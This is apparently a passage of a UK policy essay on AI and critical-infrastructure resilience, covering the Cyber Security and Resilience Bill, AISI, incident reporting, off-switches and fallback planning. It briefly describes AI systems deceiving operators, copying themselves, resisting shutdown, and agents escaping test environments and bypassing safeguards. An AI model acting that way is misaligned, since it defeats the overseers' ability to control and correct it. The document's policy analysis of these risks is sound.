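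The fire at the North Hyde substation in west London in March 2025 is an example of how little companies can know about such dependence. It cut power to up to 70,000 customers and closed Heathrow airport. Deborah Petterson of the National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public body that runs the electricity system, discussed the fire in the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Resilience of the UK's National Infrastructure* (2026). She said that Heathrow, Transport for London and National Grid had no shared understanding of how much resilience they needed.

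Data centres can also disrupt the grid when many of them switch to back-up power at once, even if this is a sensible precaution for each one. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to their own back-up supplies at almost the same moment. Demand fell by about 1,500 megawatts, and grid operators had to act to keep the voltage under control.

The data centre industry thinks people exaggerate how much electricity and water it uses. At a discussion reported in Prospect's *Data centres and Britain's resilience* in October 2026, speakers cited a forecast that data centres will account for about a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand up to 2030, and a trade body's estimate that they use 0.2 per cent of non-household water in England. These figures are a fair answer to worries about total consumption, but they are less useful for judging resilience,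 because British data centres cluster around London and the south-east, where one local fault could affect several.

### The case for using more AI

AI also prevents failures. Narayan reported in October 2026 that two government pilots had used it to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments and other public bodies. In the same month, somebody using OpenAI's tools found a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites. Smith (2026) uses this case to argue in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that defenders need AI to fix flaws as quickly as attackers can find them. Edge AI can also serve as a fallback, since it lets a site keep making decisions when it loses its outside connection.

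Predictive maintenance is just as promising, but it only prevents failures if somebody acts on its warnings. NESO's investigation of the North Hyde fire found that oil samples had shown raised moisture in the failed part in 2018, nearly seven years before the fire, and that nobody had dealt with it properly, so a better sensor would not have helped.

AI could easily make each company more reliable while making a joint failure more likely. Suppose the AI supplier in the earlier example cuts each utility's yearly risk of failure from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and half of the remaining risk is still shared. Customers would have a fifth as many failures, which is a large benefit. But the chance of losing all three utilities together would be 0.1 per cent, a thousand times higher than if each had an independent 1 per cent risk. This is a good reason to adopt the AI with a fallback rather than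 refuse it.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

In May 2026 an MP asked whether the Cabinet Office had assessed what AI-enabled attacks could do to critical national infrastructure, and whether it would publish new guidance. In his answer of 8 June, reproduced on Parallel Parliament, Dan Jarvis mentioned £90 million of new money for cyber security and a Cyber Resilience Pledge for companies to sign, but he did not say whether an assessment existed. A pledge is a weak tool against systemic risk because companies that sign it may still rely on suppliers that decline to.

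The government's main legal measure is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would update the cyber rules that have applied to essential services since 2018 and extend them to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. Ministers introduced it on 12 November 2025, and it passed the Commons on 16 June 2026 (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2025). Peers then defeated the government twice (Martin, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, 2026). They wanted regular reviews of the law and a register of hostile foreign powers. The Bill is not yet law. MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and it is due back in the Lords on 7 December.

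PauseAI UK (2026), a group that wants to pause frontier AI development, tried early on to add AI to the Bill by sending MPs a set of amendments in January. Its main concern was that nothing in the Bill required operators to be able to switch off a faulty AI system or to have anything to replace it with. An operator without a replacement has a reason to keep a compromised system running, because the alternative is a blackout. This is close to Letwin's argument for fallbacks, although the group does not mention him.

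Other campaigners and politicians have focused on emergency shutdown powers. ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* describes the Labour MP's proposal to let ministers order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, in an emergency. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that by September peers were also calling for an "AI kill switch". Such a power would settle who can give the order, but a minister would hesitate to use it on a data centre that hospitals depended on. PauseAI UK's proposal is probably more useful, because a kill switch is safe to use only if the fallback already exists.

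Ministers at first did not want the Bill to single out AI. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) records a Commons committee debate on 5 February about an amendment containing some of PauseAI UK's wording. Narayan called the Bill "technology-agnostic" and said that naming AI would give undue priority to one source of risk, and the amendment was withdrawn. In October he announced that the government was considering how the Bill could cover AI cyber and loss-of-control risks, and a government amendment followed on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help the government understand AI security incidents and prevent them from recurring, with the details left to later regulations and consultation.

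Smith objects that the amendment would give ministers broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, with little parliamentary scrutiny. If an energy company used a developer's model, the developer could become a regulated critical supplier. She worries that this would delay British access to foreign models, and cites research finding that companies already delay or withhold 7 per cent of releases in the UK compared with the United States. The delay would harm defenders. But a developer whose model runs in several utilities is in the same position as the supplier in the invented example, and it would be odd to regulate the data centre but not the model.

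### Who hears about an AI failure

Under the Bill, an operator would have to send its regulator a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. The NCSC would receive both, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Data centres and digital providers would also have to tell customers likely to be affected. The rules would cover serious breaches of a system's security even if the service kept running.

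The criteria for a serious incident are mostly based on effects, such as how many people lost the service and for how long. PauseAI UK argues that this hides the cause. If an AI system at a water company fails in a new way, the regulator may record an ordinary outage, and an electricity company using the same model would get no warning. The group wanted operators to report new kinds of AI failure, including ones that staff caught in time, and wanted the NCSC's incident team to pass the technical details to AISI within 72 hours.

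In March 2026 an MP asked how AISI learns about AI incidents in infrastructure. Narayan's reply, on Parallel Parliament, described AISI's research and its work with AI developers, but no channel through which operators' reports would reach AISI. Developers know a lot about their models, but they may not know when one makes an error at an operator's site, such as misreading a pressure gauge.

Narayan's February objection to singling out AI is reasonable for security duties, since a hospital should protect itself against every kind of attack. It is weaker for reporting, because an extra question on a form would take little effort to answer and could show that several outages that seemed unconnected had the same cause. In October he said that the government would look at how to report near misses. He also said that officials were working on a plan for incidents in which AI agents cause serious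 harm, but neither the reporting nor the plan is in place yet.

### The Carnegie paper

*Load-Bearing* came out on 3 December 2026 and concerns the United States, although Pendleton and colleagues think much of it applies elsewhere. They compare AI with the internet. American utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since, because they thought about security only afterwards. The paper calls for safeguards now, before operators build AI so deeply into their systems that removing it becomes too expensive.

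The UK is ahead of that in one respect, since it has a Bill that covers data centres and critical suppliers, and the government has said it wants to use the Bill to deal with AI. But ministers have mostly talked about attacks and incidents, whereas the Carnegie paper also covers the ordinary decision to install an AI system and let the old way of working lapse. A water company might be able to keep the old way going with a few extra staff and a day a year of running the pumps by hand. Once the last people who know how to do it have retired, the company would have to train a new team from scratch, possibly during an outage.

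## How does the AI safety agenda since Bletchley compare with resilience planning?

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is mostly about companies that run essential services, while Britain's older AI safety programme deals mainly with companies that build AI models. The programme took its present shape in November 2023, when the government held an international summit at Bletchley Park and founded what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) to build on the work of the earlier Frontier AI Taskforce. AISI tests models for dangerous abilities so that someone can act before the models cause harm. Resilience planners assume the harm has happened and work out how people will get through it.

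### The summit

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, and New Zealand joined a year later. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, says that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either because people misuse it or because it does something its developers did not intend. It expresses particular concern about cyber security, biotechnology and disinformation. The declaration imposes no legal duties, lets each country keep its own approach to regulation, and does not mention critical infrastructure or resilience.

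The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records a suggestion that any AI used in critical infrastructure "should have an infallible off-switch". According to the government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which summarises the first day's roundtables, the group on loss of control said that people should not hand certain decisions to AI at all, and that society needed to work out how to avoid relying on it too much. Another group thought that developers' precautions might not be enough and that society would need to become more resilient. The second day's roundtables covered elections, disinformation and skills, among other topics. Neither day's summaries mention how a hospital would manage after its AI had been switched off.

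The summit's practical results were about AI models. Ten countries and the EU agreed with leading AI companies to collaborate on testing the next generation of models, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China signed the summit's declaration but was not one of the ten. Countries also backed a scientific report on AI risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the UK launched its own AI safety institute.

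### AISI from 2023 to 2026

AISI's original mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it three jobs: testing advanced models, doing research, and passing information between companies, governments and researchers. The tests would cover misuse, effects on society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of control. To assess loss of control, testers would check whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people tried to intervene.

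The government said that AISI would not be a regulator, would not certify any model as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. Ministers hoped its tests would act as an early warning system, but a warning is useful only if somebody can act on it, and AISI cannot order a company to do anything.

AISI soon began to look beyond single models. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers announced up to £8.5 million for research on "systemic AI safety" (UK government, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*). In an example from the AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, an ordinary test measures how much a model could help with a cyber attack, while systemic research examines how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to that attack and how to make it less so.

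The AI Security Institute's grants are much closer to resilience planning, although it uses "systemic" loosely, for almost any effect of AI on society. Its *Strengthening AI resilience* lists 20 grants of up to £200,000, for which more than 300 applicants competed. A few would interest Letwin. The Health and Safety Executive's research centre is working on AI in high-hazard workplaces, a Leeds team on AI agents in telecoms, and a Nottingham researcher on how to investigate AI incidents and learn from them. Others, such as projects on smart wearables and on judges' use of AI, have little to do with one failure causing another.

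The AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has a Societal Resilience Team. The institute's *Navigating the uncharted* lists the team's four priorities. One is "critical overreliance", the danger that a country that depends on AI to manage its energy grids, supply chains or telecoms could suffer accidents or widespread failures. Another is the risk that AI agents trading with one another could set off a financial crash. The other two are fraud and emotional dependence on chatbots. The team plans to map where people are using frontier AI and to study how individual harms could cascade. The map would be valuable because no public one seems to exist.

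In May 2026 the AI Security Institute announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes research on societal resilience. Microsoft knows a lot about how organisations use AI, but it is also one of the suppliers they depend on, so it has an interest in what the research finds.

Testing is still AISI's best-known work. At Bletchley, the roundtable on loss of control had been reassured that AI systems "generally fail when asked to plan over time towards a goal". But in spring 2026, less than three years later, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyber attacks from start to finish. By October 2026, according to Narayan, AISI had more than 100 technical specialists and was testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

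### Avoiding surprise and coping with it

Both agendas depend on people willing to think hard about disasters that have never happened. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary in 2023, introduced AISI by quoting the Bletchley codebreaker I. J. Good: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Letwin had already written a book that was half science fiction.

AISI exists to reduce surprise, whereas Letwin's approach to resilience planning assumes that surprises will happen. In the Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), he said that Britain was weakest at "flexible responses that do not depend on having guessed what will happen".

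AISI's method has a big practical advantage. If a developer fixes a dangerous flaw in a model, everyone who uses the model is safer, but every hospital and pumping station needs a fallback. Governments also have only a handful of leading developers to deal with, which may be one reason they have made more progress on testing than on fallbacks.

Even if a model passed every safety test, the utilities that relied on it would fail together if their shared supplier's data centre burned down. Tests of the model would not reveal this risk, but Letwin's method would, because his planners would start by assuming that the supplier had failed. However, his method would not help decide whether a developer should release a model that can copy itself.

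### Independent of whom?

Letwin's proposed National Resilience Institute and AISI are both advisers without executive power, but they stand in different places.

| | AISI | Letwin's institute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position | Part of the Cabinet Office | Outside government, created by law |
| Staff | More than 100 technical specialists | About 35 |
| Main subject | AI models and their risks | The country's preparations for emergencies |
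| Special access | Unreleased models, by agreement with developers | Secret government papers |

Ministers often describe AISI's testing as independent, meaning independent of the AI companies, whereas Letwin wanted independence from ministers. In July 2026 the government moved AISI closer to ministers by transferring it to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. That office also houses an AI Taskforce whose remit is to transform public services and unlock growth, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*.

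Letwin told the Lords committee that he had struggled for years to interest colleagues in resilience. He might have envied AISI's access to the Prime Minister, to whom it can write directly, as it did on 29 November (AI Security Institute, 2026). Downing Street published the letter the next day. But if AISI ever concludes that hospitals are adopting AI too quickly, it will have to say so while part of an office that is encouraging them to adopt it. There is no sign that AISI has softened its advice, but it would be under less pressure to do so if it reported to Parliament.

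AISI's history also counts against Letwin's prediction to the committee that ministers would have to create his body very soon after a crisis, because people forget. Rishi Sunak's government created AISI without an AI disaster to prompt it, and the institute survived the change of government in 2024. AISI may have been easier to accept because its main job is to examine private companies, whereas Letwin's body would examine Whitehall.

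AISI depends more on those companies than the word "independent" suggests. Narayan said in October that officials had spent weeks working with developers and the American government "to retain access" to models before their release, which implies that Britain could lose that access. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow. A legal right to test models would remove some of this difficulty, at least for companies that want to sell in Britain.

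### A declaration and an imagined convention

*Apocalypse How?* imagines a United Nations convention on protecting networks. Such a convention would bind the states that ratified it, unlike the Bletchley Declaration, which is not binding. Several participants at the Bletchley summit already thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing.

The declaration's weakness probably helped to get it signed. The United States and China could both accept a text that left them free to do as they liked. A treaty with binding duties would have taken much longer, if they had agreed to one at all.

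A treaty on AI would also be harder to keep than one on networks. Protecting a grid against solar storms costs a country some money but gives its rivals no advantage, whereas a country that restrains its AI developers may fall behind one that secretly doesn't. Each country would therefore want proof that the others were complying. Narayan said in October that the government would explore how British expertise in hardware could help check claims about how companies develop and run AI. Until such checks exist, an AI treaty would depend largely on trust, much as the declaration does.

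### Where the solar storm is a poor guide

Unlike a solar storm, which passes and does not react to what people do, an out-of-control AI system might keep going and might change its behaviour when people try to stop it. This makes two of Letwin's fallbacks-first ideas harder to apply.

What a hospital needs depends on how long the emergency lasts. The blackout in Letwin's story lasts five days, so a hospital with a week's diesel would get through it. If engineers cannot say when it will be safe to turn the computers back on, a fixed stock is not enough, and the hospital needs a supply of diesel that does not depend on those computers.

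The other is publicity. Letwin wants ministers to announce their fallbacks in advance, but a hostile AI system, like a human attacker, could read the announcement. How much this matters depends on the fallback. An attacker could target a back-up data centre, but a printed list of frail residents is very hard to attack through a network, even for somebody who knows it exists. Letwin's preference for analogue methods may therefore suit AI threats better than solar storms.

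A more basic difficulty is that some disasters leave nothing to fall back on. At the 2021 hearing, Lord Triesman asked whether some events were so serious that "you would have to plan so that they could not happen even once". He had added this to a longer question about how to create a new resilience body. Letwin answered only the longer question, and the other two witnesses did not address Triesman's added point either.

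A danger with a 1 per cent chance of striking each year has about a 40 per cent chance of striking at least once in 50 years, since $1-0.99^{50}\approx0.39$. That may be tolerable for a power cut, because the country can learn from the first one and cope better with the next. Letwin expects planners to learn by trial and error, which is awkward here because it assumes that there will be a next time. If the first disaster kills most people, or leaves them permanently unable to regain control, the only useful preparation would have been to reduce the 1 per cent chance.

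The AI safety agenda is right to put prevention first for disasters of that kind, but it is uncertain how often this argument applies. Participants in the Bletchley roundtable said it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that escaped human control to that degree, but there was not enough evidence to rule it out.

### What an off-switch is worth

A defender of Letwin could still reply that prevention can depend on fallbacks, because a country can switch off a faulty AI system only if it can manage without the system. Letwin has not said this himself. It is an inference from his argument and from the discussion at Bletchley of an off-switch.

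Suppose that a minister thinks there is a probability *p* that a widely used AI system is out of control. Shutting it down costs *C*, whether or not the suspicion is right, and prevents a loss of *L* if it is. On average, shutting down is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose *L* is £100 billion, and *C* is £10 billion because hospitals and banks would stop working. The minister should then wait until the probability reaches 10 per cent. If fallbacks kept most of those services going and cut *C* to £1 billion, 1 per cent would be enough. The minister could therefore act on weaker evidence, and probably sooner, which matters if the system is adapting in the meantime.

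For the very worst disasters, where *L* is enormous, the formula justifies a shutdown on the faintest suspicion, with or without fallbacks. A real minister would be unlikely to act that way, because a false alarm would certainly do damage and everyone would know who had caused it. Fallbacks would help mainly by making the decision easier.

The reply has limits, because a British minister cannot switch off a model that is running in another country or has copied itself to thousands of machines, and switching a model off is too late if it has already helped somebody release a pathogen. The argument works best for AI inside Britain's own infrastructure, where the state can switch it off and the fallback would be used the same day.

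### Proposals for an AI emergency

Some people were trying to combine AI safety with resilience planning before Bletchley. In August 2023, *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023) called the UK "inadequately resilient" to the risks of AI. The guide was published by the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which had published the report that Letwin endorsed in 2021. It recommends policies for each stage of an AI system's life, from design and training, through first use, to gradual spread through society.

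Most of these policies are about how companies build and release AI, so "resilience" in the title largely means prevention. The exception is a proposal for "red lines" in critical infrastructure. Janjeva and colleagues wanted the government to say where nobody should use autonomous agents, and to explain why people must stay in control of functions such as the power supply. Such a red line would also preserve a fallback by keeping the staff who run the system by hand. It would be hard to enforce, because an operator who approves a hundred of an AI agent's suggestions an hour is nominally in control but probably isn't checking many of them.

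Later proposals have concentrated on emergency powers. A September 2025 report on AI security incidents by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, quoted in Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, found that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 after AI agents had escaped from test environments and bypassed safeguards. They identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including no power to stop dangerous AI and no legal right of access to models.

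Another of the ten gaps is the need for stronger safeguards before an "irreversible release". Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can take it back. If the model is dangerous enough, its release is the kind of event Triesman was asking about, and only prevention is adequate. The list is weaker on resilience, since none of the ten gaps is about keeping essential services running after somebody has used the power to stop.

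The government's plan for incidents involving AI agents is at an early stage. Narayan gave it three aims: to establish what has gone wrong, to contain the risks and to support the people affected. The third aim is resilience planning in the ordinary sense. However, he named the National Cyber Security Centre, AISI and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport as partners, but not the departments responsible for energy, health or transport, which would have to provide much of that support.

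It is also unclear who would be in charge. Lord O'Donnell told the Lords committee in 2021 that if he could have just one thing in a crisis, it would be clarity about who is in charge. An exercise would be a cheap way to find out. Officials could tell a few hospitals, banks and energy companies that a major AI supplier had been shut down that morning and would stay shut for a week, and see whom they called. The exercise could be part of Letwin's programme of two large simulations in each Parliament.

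The subject has begun to reach people who do not specialise in AI. In December 2026 the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, published *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*, a paper advising Andy Burnham's government.

O'Malley (2026), in *The case for Nightingale Datacentres*, admires AISI but doubts that it is enough. He argues that AI now finds flaws in software faster than people can fix them by traditional methods. The internet company Cloudflare found more than 2,000 bugs, about 400 of them critical, when it tried Anthropic's Mythos model on its own code. His title recalls the Nightingale hospitals that the NHS set up in 2020 to provide extra beds for Covid patients.

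There is a reasonable case for holding computing power in reserve. After a major attack, everybody would want to use AI to repair their systems at once, and British organisations might be behind American customers in the queue. But a reserve data centre needs electricity and telecoms, so it would be useless in the blackout that Letwin describes. It would also need engineers who were not already busy with the same emergency elsewhere. Staffing was a problem for the Nightingale hospitals, which treated few patients partly because the NHS did not have enough spare nurses.
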